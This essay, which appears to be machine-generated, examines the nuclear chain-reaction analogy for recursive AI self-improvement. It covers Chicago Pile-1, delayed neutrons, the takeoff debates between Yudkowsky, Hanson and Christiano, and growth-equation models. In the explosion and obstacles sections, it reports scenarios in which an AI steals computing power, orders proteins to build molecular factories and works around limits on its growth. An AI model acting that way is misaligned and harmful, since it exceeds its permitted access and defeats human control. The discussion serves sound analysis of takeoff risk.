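# The nuclear chain-reaction analogy for recursive self-improvement

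## Self-improvement and the physics of a fission pile

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which then helps more; people may still take part in it. The best-known claim about such a loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In a briefer statement of the idea, in the earlier report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion begins once people have designed a machine that is "good enough"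 to design a better one. The
 words "good enough" imply a threshold above which each improvement leads to more, though machines below it may help their designers without starting an explosion.

A nuclear pile, the earliest kind of reactor, has a threshold above which its chain reaction grows and below which it dies away, and physicists can calculate where that threshold lies. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) used the pile to introduce the question of whether gains in intelligence would die away or compound when reinvested in producing more intelligence. Whether AI development has a comparable threshold is disputed, and much of the argument depends on details of the pile's well-understood behaviour that short retellings leave out.

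### The multiplication factor

A nucleus of uranium-235 can split when a neutron strikes it. *Piles of piles*, a short tutorial by Reed (2020), explains that each split, or fission, releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Many of these neutrons instead escape through the surface of the material or are lost to uranium-238, which makes up 99.3 per cent of natural uranium and tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting. The designers of the first piles overcame the losses to uranium-238 by spreading lumps of uranium through graphite, a moderator, which slows neutrons down and captures few of them. For a slow neutron, the chance of splitting a given uranium-235 nucleus is more than 200 times the chance of being captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus, which is enough to make up for the rarity of uranium-235.

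The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. A pile is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1 and supercritical when k is above 1.

Everything an experimenter can do to k changes it smoothly. Extra layers of uranium and graphite give a neutron more chances to strike uranium before it reaches the edge, so a slightly smaller fraction escapes and k rises a little. A control rod covered in cadmium, which strongly absorbs neutrons, lowers k, and each inch pulled out of the pile leaves a few more neutrons for the chain. Impurities in the uranium and graphite also capture neutrons, so when Enrico Fermi and his colleagues began measuring k at Columbia University in 1941, nobody knew whether it could exceed 1. Their first large lattice had a reproduction factor of 0.87. They then removed the iron cans that had held the uranium oxide,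 because the iron was absorbing neutrons, and the next lattice reached 0.918.

A subcritical pile still multiplies neutrons. A few uranium nuclei are always splitting spontaneously, which gives the pile a weak but steady source of neutrons. Suppose that one source neutron enters the chain. On average it leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. The total, counting the original, is

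1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99, and about 1,667 at k = 0.9994. It is finite for any k below 1, so a subcritical pile with a steady source settles at a steady level of activity, which is higher when k is higher.

The formula also lets an experimenter predict the threshold before reaching it. As k approaches 1, the total grows without limit, but its reciprocal, 1 − k, shrinks steadily to zero. The experimenter can plot the reciprocal of the neutron count against the size of the pile and extend the curve to find where it will reach zero. Fermi did a version of this in Chicago in November 1942. As his pile grew, he divided the square of its radius by the measured intensity, and the result fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 320 at the 19th, 270 at the 25th and 149 at the 36th. From such measurements he placed the critical point between layers 56 and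 57.

This advance warning depended on knowing what to plot. Fermi's teams had built and tested thirty smaller, subcritical piles before the full-sized one. Someone who knew only that all thirty had settled at a steady level would have had no reason to expect the next to behave differently.

### The experiment of 2 December 1942

Workers began building the full-sized pile, Chicago Pile-1, in mid-November in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's sports ground. Argonne National Laboratory, which grew out of the project, lists 57 layers, 380 tons of graphite, 40 tons of uranium oxide and six tons of uranium metal in its history *Atoms forge a Scientific Revolution*. As the structure neared critical size, the builders kept cadmium rods inside it to hold k down. A participant quoted in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) remembered a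 reaction "that we could control in a very predictable manner". The crew laid the last layer on the afternoon of 1 December. Two of Fermi's physicists, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, took measurements, concluded that the pile would sustain a chain reaction once the rods came out, and locked the rods in place until the next day.

*The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) uses interviews with those present and the paper chart that recorded the neutron intensity to reconstruct what happened next. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reprints the narrative with notes and corrections.

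At 10:37 in the morning, with the other rods already out, the physicist George Weil pulled the last rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. Fermi pointed to a spot on the chart and predicted that the trace would rise to it and level off, which it did within a few minutes. Weil pulled the rod out another foot seven minutes later and another six inches at 11:00, then moved it twice more before 11:30. Each time, the activity rose and leveled off where Fermi had predicted. At 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because its trip level was set too low, and Fermi called a break for lunch.

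At 2:50 that afternoon, pulling the rod out another foot drove the pen off the paper. The team had to change the scale, but the trace still levelled off, and it did so again after six more inches at 3:20. Fermi then asked for one more foot and told Arthur Compton, who directed the project, that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb". He worked out the rate of rise on his slide rule, then repeated the calculation about a minute later and again three minutes after that. A constant proportional rate of rise means exponential growth, which means that k has passed 1. "The curve is exponential," he announced. At 3:53 he had Zinn drop the emergency rod, and the activity collapsed.

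The Nuclear Museum gives k as 1.0006 and the power as half a watt. Withdrawing the last foot of rod was therefore much like withdrawing the foot before it, and changed k by perhaps a tenth of one per cent. Before that change the pen's trace levelled off, but afterwards it kept rising.

The duration of the growth is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Yudkowsky, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, says the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the resulting rise as about 16,000-fold, which is fourteen doublings. The 28 minutes run from 3:25, when Allardice and Trapnell say the rod was last moved, to the shutdown at 3:53. The American Physical Society gives the same starting time and duration. But a footnote in the Department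 of Energy's edition reports that Anderson corrected the starting time to 3:36, "now the accepted official time", although the main text still describes the group watching for twenty-eight minutes. Argonne instead dates the achievement of the chain reaction itself to 3:53 and adds that it "had taken 28 minutes".

If the official start and the recorded stop are both right, the pile ran for 17 minutes. At one doubling every two minutes, that is eight and a half doublings, or about a 360-fold increase. Another reported run time, four and a half minutes at half a watt, is even shorter. The chart shows that the growth was exponential, but the 16,000-fold figure deserves little weight.

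### Why the pile was slow enough to stop

Growth that doubles every minute or two seems puzzlingly slow at first. Textbooks usually put the generation time in a graphite pile, the interval between one fission and the next fission it causes, at about a millisecond. In AI development, the counterpart would be the time between one improvement and the next one it makes possible. At a thousand generations a second, even a k of 1.0006 should double the number of neutrons in about a second.

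It did not do so because a few of the neutrons arrive late. About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission come from the later decay of the fragments, between a fraction of a second and about a minute after the fission. Physicists call these delayed neutrons and the rest prompt neutrons. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) makes this distinction central to the difference between a reactor and a bomb, because k in a reactor includes the delayed neutrons, which are slow enough to allow control, whereas k in a bomb includes only prompt neutrons.

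With a total k of 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone are subcritical, with a multiplication factor of about 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.9941. Every prompt chain dies out after a total of about 1/(1 − 0.9941), or 170 neutrons. But the chain leaves behind fragments that later emit about 170 × 0.0065, or 1.10, delayed neutrons, and each of these starts a new prompt chain. The reaction therefore grows by about a tenth per round, and each round takes as long as the fragments take to decay, 12.5 seconds on average.

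Reactor physicists compress this argument into a formula:

T ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ).

Here T is the period, the time in which the activity grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), β is the delayed fraction, and λ is the average decay rate of the fragments. The reactivity, ρ, equals (k − 1)/k, which is very nearly k − 1 when k is close to 1. This is the "one-group" version because it treats several kinds of fragment, with different decay rates, as a single kind. With β = 0.0065, ρ = 0.0006 and λ = 0.08 per second, the period is 0.0059/0.000048, or about 123 seconds. Multiplying by the natural logarithm of 2 gives a doubling time of about 85 seconds.

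The calculated doubling time is close enough to the reported two minutes to show that the mechanism is right. The formula gives a period of almost exactly two minutes, so somebody may have mistaken the period for the doubling time. The one-group approximation is too coarse to settle this, and k = 1.0006 is itself rounded.

Reactor experiments still use the same narrow band between critical and prompt critical. *Measurements of effective delayed neutron fraction in a fast neutron reactor* (2015) describes how physicists held a reactor about 12 per cent of the way across this band, at powers between half a watt and five watts, and determined the reactivity from the measured growth period. The Chicago pile had gone about 9 per cent of the way across.

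Prompt criticality is the point at which prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction without the delayed ones. It lies at ρ = β, or a total k of roughly 1.0065. Beyond it, the growth rate depends on the generation time of the prompt neutrons rather than the decay of the fission fragments. Yudkowsky writes that a pile with a k of 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone would have doubled "every tenth of a second". This looks about ten times too fast for a graphite pile. At 0.06 per cent growth per generation, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, or about 1.2 seconds if each lasts one millisecond. Doubling in a tenth of a second would require generations shorter than a tenth of a millisecond, which is closer to a water-moderated reactor.

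The correction does not weaken his point much. The eight and a half doublings that took Fermi's pile 17 minutes would have taken about ten seconds on prompt neutrons alone. An operator moving a rod by hand and calculating with a slide rule could not have counted on stopping it.

The companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book overstates the result, however, when it says that a reactor that goes 0.65 per cent further "explodes". Reed points out that a reactor cannot become a bomb, because its reaction is far too slow and it would melt first. A meltdown in the middle of Chicago would still have been a disaster. Yudkowsky says that k may be around 2.3 in a nuclear weapon. Over ten generations, that value would multiply the neutrons about 4,000-fold, while a k of 1.0006 would increase them by 0.6 per cent.

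### What "abrupt" can mean

People who disagree about whether self-improving AI would take off abruptly may mean different things by "abruptly", and the pile analogy helps to separate these meanings. The word can describe a jump in k, in the growth rate or in the eventual outcome.

In the Chicago pile, the multiplication factor, k, rose gradually as Weil pulled out the control rod by inches and feet. Adding a layer of bricks would have raised k by a larger step, but the steps near layer 57 were no larger than the earlier ones.

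The growth rate passes smoothly through zero at k = 1. Without a source of stray neutrons, the one-group formula gives a decline of about 0.7 per cent a second at k = 0.9994 and growth of about 0.8 per cent a second at 1.0006. The rate climbs much more steeply as k approaches prompt criticality, though still continuously. The doubling time is 85 seconds at 1.0006, about 48 seconds at 1.001, about 10 seconds at 1.003, and about a second once k is slightly past 1.0065. This steep rise comes well after the pile has become self-sustaining. A person who fears growth too fast to control is therefore worried about prompt criticality, and showing that k will exceed 1 does not establish that it will reach that point.

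Only the eventual outcome changes discontinuously at k = 1. Activity approaches a ceiling when k is just below 1, but the equations have no ceiling when k is just above it. In his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that a repeating cycle is "in one sense" continuous, then compared k = 0.9994 with k = 1.0006 to show how much a small increase can matter.

A worked case makes the point more exactly. Take a pile that has settled at k = 0.998, where its activity is 500 times what the source alone would supply. Now move the rod so that k becomes either 0.9999 or 1.0001. With the same values of β and λ as before, the one-group equations give these levels, again as multiples of the source:

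| Time after the rod moves | k = 0.9999 | k = 1.0001 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 minutes | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| 10 minutes | 5,500 | 12,600 |
| 1 hour | 9,900 | 950,000 |
| Eventual level | 10,000 | no limit in the equations |

After two minutes, the supercritical pile is only 25% ahead of the subcritical one, and both are rising. After an hour, it is ahead by a factor of nearly a hundred. The subcritical pile has almost reached its maximum, while the supercritical pile is doubling about every nine minutes.

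The outcome therefore jumps at k = 1 only if the pile runs forever. Over any fixed period, the final level changes continuously with k, however steeply. In a real pile, control rods will eventually stop a growing reaction, or its heat will damage the pile. How much crossing k = 1 matters in practice depends on how many times the reaction doubles before that happens.

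## The analogy and where the two cases differ

Within eight years of the Chicago experiment, two mathematicians had suggested that minds or machines might have a critical size too. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) compared them to an atomic pile while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He allowed that a machine given an idea may respond and then fall quiet, as the disturbance from a stray neutron dies away in a subcritical pile. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, so that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical and may turn the same idea into a whole theory. He judged animal minds "very definitely" subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

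Turing gave no evidence for this classification and described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". His question was also narrower than the one people now ask about self-improving AI. He asked whether ideas multiply in a mind, which could happen endlessly without the mind becoming any cleverer.

John von Neumann had come closer to self-improvement in a December 1949 lecture at the University of Illinois. Arthur Burks edited the lecture and published it in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann compared machines by their "complication", or roughly how difficult and involved a task they can do. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as instructions for the work. This suggests that complication falls with each generation. But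 living things reproduce, and over evolutionary time simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants.

Von Neumann reconciled the two observations by proposing a critical size. A machine below that size can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build others that are as complicated or more so, and the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size would be millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds.

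The words "if properly arranged" mean that size is necessary for explosive growth but not sufficient. Von Neumann also warned that his claim would stay vague until somebody defined complication properly, as physicists had had to define energy and entropy. A later mathematical paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, replaces complication with an exactly defined "generation rank". It proves that this rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases, but that a threshold exists. The paper is about offspring that match their parents' ability to reproduce, which is a weaker achievement than surpassing them.

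### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky argued for a threshold in self-improving AI before he used the pile to illustrate it. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, his opening contribution to a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote that a weak AI "does nothing" to improve itself because it lacks the skill. He argued that an AI able to redesign its own way of designing things would be new in the history of life, since natural selection and the human brain had both produced a long series of improvements while changing very little themselves. He called this "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

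Yudkowsky turned to the nuclear pile that November in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where he called its analogy to self-improving AI "inexact" and left the details for the reader to work out. He suggested that if an AI's improvements regularly triggered others, an observer could ignore the differences between them and ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report treated that factor as an economic quantity, the return on cognitive reinvestment, which means using the output of thinking to produce more or better thinking. He pointed out in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and said he was not arguing by analogy. The main text largely supports this. It uses values of k to label three positions on the intelligence explosion, but the argument for each position has nothing to do with uranium.

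A k below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle". In many computer science problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work w into improving itself would then gain only log(w). If it puts that gain into further improvement, it reaches log(w + log(w)), and more rounds soon make no difference. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the results are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651. Each round adds about one per cent as much as the round before, so k is about 0.01. In this scenario, engineers could build a machine as capable as von Neumann and find that it was not worth the money, because the easy discoveries were gone and a million such machines would achieve only logarithmically more than one.

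A k just above 1 gives "intelligence combustion". World output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as intelligent people constantly reinvested their discoveries. On this view, that growth suggests civilisation's k is slightly above 1. AIs would enter the economy a few tasks at a time, and no single AI would contribute much compared with seven billion people. Growth would therefore speed up gradually, perhaps until the world economy took between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributed this position roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

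Steady growth is weak evidence that k is near 1, because the growth rate depends on the generation time as well as on k. Growth of 3 per cent a year fits a k of 1.03 if each generation takes one year, but it fits a k of 2.4 equally well if each takes thirty years.

The "intelligence explosion" needs a prompt k well above 1. Yudkowsky's main argument for it is that people have compounded the gains from farming, science and computers, but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could reinvest its gains in its own equivalents of all three, so its growth should be much faster than ours. He also appealed to the record of human evolution. In his illustration, an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on other computers. By the time those gains run out, it can work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins from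 laboratories by email and use them to build molecular factories, which then make faster processors.

Improvements an AI can make quickly, such as rewriting software or renting servers, correspond to prompt neutrons, while improvements that wait for chip factories, which take years to build, correspond to delayed neutrons. An explosion requires the quick improvements to sustain the loop by themselves. AI development could therefore have a total k above 1 and still grow only as fast as people could build factories.

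### Does near-critical AI come years earlier or days earlier?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In a published online conversation about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected that even simple, continuous models of self-improvement do not behave as Christiano's argument requires, since a multiplication factor of 0.999 leads to a vastly different result from one of 1.001. He accepted that a weaker predecessor would exist, just as there had been an almost critical pile in Chicago "one hour earlier", but he objected that Christiano's "before" suggested five years when it might mean five days.

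Christiano expected AI to double the speed of the whole field's research at some point, then again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. In his view, AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so the first doubling after that should take around a year rather than a few weeks. He argued that if some system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month and would have got there first. Yudkowsky suggested, among other possibilities, that the decisive system might be the first whose multiplication factor passed 1. Christiano called such models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on it.

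Taken literally, the analogy supports much of what Christiano said. Suppose human researchers correspond to the steady neutron source. By the formula for a subcritical pile, total progress at k = 0.5 is then twice what people would achieve alone, rising to four times at k = 0.75 and ten times at k = 0.9. AI would noticeably speed up research long before k reached 1. Growth just above that threshold would also be slow, as it was in Chicago.

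For takeoff to come without warning, k would have to pass through this whole range quickly. Christiano suggested this could happen if people refused to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. That would be like pulling a control rod all the way out at once, and he thought a sudden takeoff would then be very likely.

The pile doesn't show how fast k would rise in AI, because Weil moved the rod at whatever speed Fermi chose. Progress in AI is also hard to measure. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could chart real progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano proposed tracking how much less computing power a given task needs each year, which Yudkowsky thought worth measuring but not obviously relevant. They also struggled to find predictions about the years before takeoff on which they clearly disagreed.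 If their views imply much the same events until k passes 1, ordinary progress before that point is weak evidence for either.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more modest claim in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that the physics is the same on both sides of the critical point and that the multiplication factor k passes through it smoothly. They call the change in behaviour at that point a "threshold effect" and think AI will probably meet one. It could come from AIs building smarter AIs, or from AI gaining an ability it lacks, such as long-term memory. They cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has such thresholds, and say that nobody knows how far away the next one is.

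They add that their main conclusion, that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it, does not depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people, however long that takes. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one could leave less time to respond. Showing that AI has no critical point would therefore weaken their case for urgency but not the rest of the book's argument.

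### Neutrons, bricks and fire

In a pile, the number of neutrons and k are separate quantities. At low power, the number of neutrons has almost no effect on k, so the reaction in a pile at k = 0.99 will die down however many neutrons an experimenter fires into it. The simplest models of self-improvement have only one quantity, intelligence, whose level determines how fast it grows. Any threshold in such a model has to be a level of intelligence.

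Fire may therefore be a better comparison. A log keeps burning if it is hot enough for the flames to replace the heat it loses, and otherwise goes out. Heat is both what grows and what must pass the threshold. Von Neumann's "complication" is like heat in this respect, whereas Turing's ideas are like neutrons.

A defender of the analogy can account for accumulated improvements by treating neutrons as the improvements now under way and the pile as the AI itself, including every improvement made so far. An improvement stays in the AI and affects its search for the next one, whereas a neutron disappears when a nucleus absorbs it. As a result, k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, changes as the process continues. A better AI may find further improvements more easily, which raises k, but it will also have used up the easiest ones, which lowers k.

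A small calculation shows how much depends on the balance between these effects. In it, three loops all begin with an improvement of size 1 and a k of 1.1, so the next improvement has size 1.1. After each round, k falls by 1 per cent in the first loop, stays the same in the second, and rises by 1 per cent in the third.

| Change in k after each round | Size of improvement after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
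|---|---:|---:|
| Falls by 1% | 1.65 | 0.0005 |
| Stays the same | 2.6 | 117 |
| Rises by 1% | 4.1 | 23 million |

All three loops start supercritical, and after ten rounds they are within a factor of three of each other. By then the loop with the falling k has reached its peak, and its improvements then shrink to almost nothing. Someone who measured k today and found it above 1 would not know which of these futures to expect.

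In their account of Chicago Pile-1 in *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the possibility that Fermi's theory had missed some effect that increased k as the neutrons multiplied. They suggest that if this effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 faster than anyone could drop in emergency cadmium, there would be a "Chicago Exclusion Zone" today. Designers can also build in the opposite effect, so that the chain reaction slows down when the reactor overheats.

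Fermi could treat k as fixed between movements of the control rod because the millionth generation of neutrons met practically the same conditions as the first. Uranium-235 nuclei are alike, and running the pile at half a watt for half an hour would have used up fewer than one in ten trillion of them.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that research differs from a nuclear chain reaction because the same software improvement can't be applied repeatedly to the same line of code. Each improvement has to be new. He concluded that a self-improving AI would not follow the nearly perfect exponential curve of a uranium heap. He also noted that discoveries are too unlike each other to have an obvious common unit, and that economists seldom measure how many discoveries it takes to produce another. Readers directed him to the literature on endogenous growth, which tries to explain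 where technological progress comes from.

He gets around the problem by using an average multiplication factor, which is reasonable for describing the past. Economists also average over unlike events when they calculate a growth rate. Using the average to predict is riskier. A physicist can expect the next billion fissions to resemble the last billion, but a few large discoveries may account for much of the progress in AI, and the next few may be easier or harder to find.

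### Obstacles and foresight

Another difference suggests that an AI could be harder to stop than a pile. Yudkowsky observed that when an operator pushes a cadmium rod into a uranium pile, the bricks do not push it back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. An AI with a goal may look for a way around whatever is limiting its growth and, depending on its preferences, might steal poorly defended computing power. For this reason he thought the problem had more in common with economics than with physics.

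This is a fair point about control, but a weaker reason to expect k to be high. People and companies work round obstacles all the time, and the resulting economic growth is a few per cent a year. The owners, competitors and governments around an AI can adapt as well. Cleverness also helps only if there is another way round the obstacle. If each improvement needs a month-long experiment, an AI will have every reason to look for a faster one, but it may not find one.

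The people in the squash court were safe mainly because Fermi could use theory to predict when the trace would stop levelling off. Nobody has a comparable theory of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he did not expect anyone to predict the exact step at which an AI would take off, the way Fermi had predicted the pile's critical point to within a foot of control rod. He hoped to answer the larger question of whether self-improving AI could become critical or supercritical at all.

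Readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* disagreed about whether Fermi's example supported Hanson or Yudkowsky. One commenter thought it better supported Hanson, who had made a definite forecast from an established body of theory, while Yudkowsky was offering general warnings that such forecasts can fail. Another replied that Fermi had known the mechanism and confirmed his predictions by experiment, whereas Hanson was extrapolating roughly from a few historical events and Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical or physical model either. This second commenter's description of both men's work seems accurate as of 2008.

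Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ignorance should make people more cautious. They imagine two characters arguing over a heap of bricks that mysteriously warm one another. One is unconcerned because scientists cannot agree where the dangerous threshold is. The other answers that if leading scientists fear an explosion and cannot calculate when it would start, people should stop adding bricks until they understand them. If Anyone Builds It also gives an example of a good theory failing. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test had three times its expected yield because the designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, an isotope in its fuel, would be inert.

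The cautious character's advice is sound if there is good reason to believe that a threshold exists. In the dialogue there is, because every available model of the bricks has one. Models of AI disagree about whether there is a threshold. In the logarithmic model behind the fizzle, for example, a larger initial investment makes k smaller, so adding computing power never brings the loop closer to criticality. Uncertainty about which model is right may still justify caution, but that argument depends on how much is at stake and on the probability that a threshold exists, which cannot be estimated from the bricks.

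### The pile and the bomb

Nuclear history contains a second abrupt change, which is easy to confuse with criticality. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), written for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, distinguishes the two. As late as 1940, no explosive had even double the power of TNT. Five years later the strongest was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. This was a jump in what a technology could do from one year to the next, whereas criticality is a change in how a single pile behaves as someone adds material to it.

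The jump in explosive power came mostly from the energy source. Ordinary explosives also depend on chain reactions, but chemical ones. Nuclear reactions release far more energy, and no reactions in nature fall in between. Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI.

She also considered another way criticality might explain the jump. A nuclear explosive needs a certain amount and density of uranium to work at all, which could be why nobody built weak nuclear weapons first and improved them gradually. But physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if the weapons had grown stronger steadily over that period, explosives would still have made progress that would have taken about a thousand years at the earlier rate, so criticality can explain only a tiny part of the jump.

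The distinction matters because Yudkowsky has used nuclear technology in both senses. In the 2021 conversation, he and Christiano discussed historical cases in which a key insight brought a sudden gain. His suggestions included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Fission weapons may be a good example of a technology that arrived abruptly, but that doesn't support the claim that self-improvement has a critical point.

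### What the comparison can establish

Hanson thought the argument over analogies was misconceived. His forecasts drew on the speed-ups in growth that came with farming and industry, and Yudkowsky had dismissed them as resting on "surface analogies". Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post of November 2008, that all useful reasoning ignores some details to concentrate on others. For instance, to calculate how much energy a hammer delivers, one needs its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy lost in recoil, but not the rest of its shape and material. An abstraction should be judged by whether it keeps the details that matter to the question.

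Hanson preferred abstractions that had already proved useful elsewhere. In his June 2008 reply to Yudkowsky, he contrasted his own "long-vetted" ideas from social science with what he called Yudkowsky's "untested" theory. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he said that the ideas he relied on most came from research on economic growth. That record is some evidence for those ideas, but it comes from economies in which people did the inventing. The dispute is about whether the same ideas would hold once machines did it.

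Hanson published his post five days before Yudkowsky introduced the pile analogy, so he was defending his own method rather than attacking the analogy. His test still applies to it. The analogy captures the feedback, in which each event causes others, and the losses that can make the feedback die out. It leaves out how each improvement affects the search for the next, and the three loops in the table show that this effect can decide the outcome.

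The pile is still a good counterexample to the common inference that if AI improves in small steps, its consequences must also grow in small steps. Weil's last pull on the rod is one exception, which is enough to show that the inference is unreliable, even though uranium is not intelligent. But one exception doesn't show how often the inference fails. To show that AI has a critical point, or to locate it, someone would have to find out how much further improvement each improvement in AI causes, and how that amount changes as AI gets better.

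## Growth equations on either side of the threshold

Mathematical models of self-improvement usually start from an equation for how fast an AI improves at each level of capability:

dA/dt = c·A^p.

Here A is the AI's capability on some numerical scale, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, describes the feedback, so doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p.

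At p = 0, capability does not affect the growth rate, so A grows linearly. At p = ½, A grows roughly as the square of time. At p = 1, growth is exponential, and A doubles at regular intervals. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so doublings get slower when p is below 1 and faster when p is above 1. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes three months and the third six weeks. Infinitely many doublings fit into one year, so under this equation A reaches infinity at the end of that year.

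*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this singular growth. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that point, and Ord suggests reading these equations the same way.

The threshold at p = 1 differs from the threshold in a uranium pile. In a simple pile with no outside source of neutrons, the number of neutrons changes at a rate proportional to itself, so p is always 1. The pile's threshold is at k = 1, where c changes sign. Below it, c is negative because the pile loses neutrons faster than it makes them. In the growth models, c is positive on both sides of the threshold. An AI with p below 1 therefore keeps improving without limit, unlike a subcritical pile, which dies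 down, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The exponent can come from the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Efficiency here means how much AI work a fixed stock of computers can do. If R is the total research to date, then A is proportional to R^r. While people do the research at a steady rate, R rises in a straight line and A grows as t^r. Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the hardware stays the same. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run, so R now grows at a rate proportional to A. Combining the two relations gives

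dR/dt ∝ R^r and dA/dt ∝ A^(2 − 1/r).

So p = 2 − 1/r, and p passes 1 exactly when r does. This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If they duplicate each other's work, p is lower. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, because the AIs need less compute to run but don't become cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since real AIs could also work on becoming cleverer.

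### Would a gradual takeoff be a coincidence?

In December 2008, soon after he introduced the pile analogy, Yudkowsky argued on mathematical grounds that a gradual takeoff was unlikely. He began with an investor who owns a bond. Her total earnings grow linearly if she spends the interest each year, but exponentially if she uses it to buy more bonds. Reinvestment replaces a process that depends on time, y = F(t), with one that depends on its own output, dy/dt = F(y).

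Yudkowsky thought AI would go through the same change. Unchanging human brains had already produced roughly exponential progress, and an AI would use that progress to improve the intelligence producing it. He wrote that this process "should either flatline or blow up", and that anything in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

He gave two examples of self-improvement that levels off. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, can optimise itself once and run perhaps 50 per cent faster, but optimising itself again brings no further gain. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stopped improving.

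The bond argument leads to the same equation as the returns to research. If steady research makes A grow as t^r, feeding the output back gives dR/dt ∝ R^r. Growth then speeds up only if r is above 1, meaning that a constant research effort would raise efficiency faster than linearly.

Past exponential progress cannot settle this, because the research effort behind it was not constant. In the growth theory that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, new ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers could not sustain exponential growth in technology, which depends on a growing population. Feeding the historical curve back into itself therefore counts some of the feedback twice. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in a postscript, where he attributed the exponential growth of human resources to physical reinvestment and said he was unsure whether knowledge had grown exponentially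 at all.

He was right that exactly exponential growth would be a coincidence, since it requires p to be exactly 1, but a takeoff can be gradual without being exactly exponential. The table shows how long an AI would take to become about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) if the first doubling took six months.

| Returns to research, r | Growth exponent, p | Length of tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | Time until A is infinite |
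|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 28.5 months | 148 months | never |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.4 months | 62 months | never |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 5.6 months | 58 months | 73 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 2.1 months | 38 months | 55 months |

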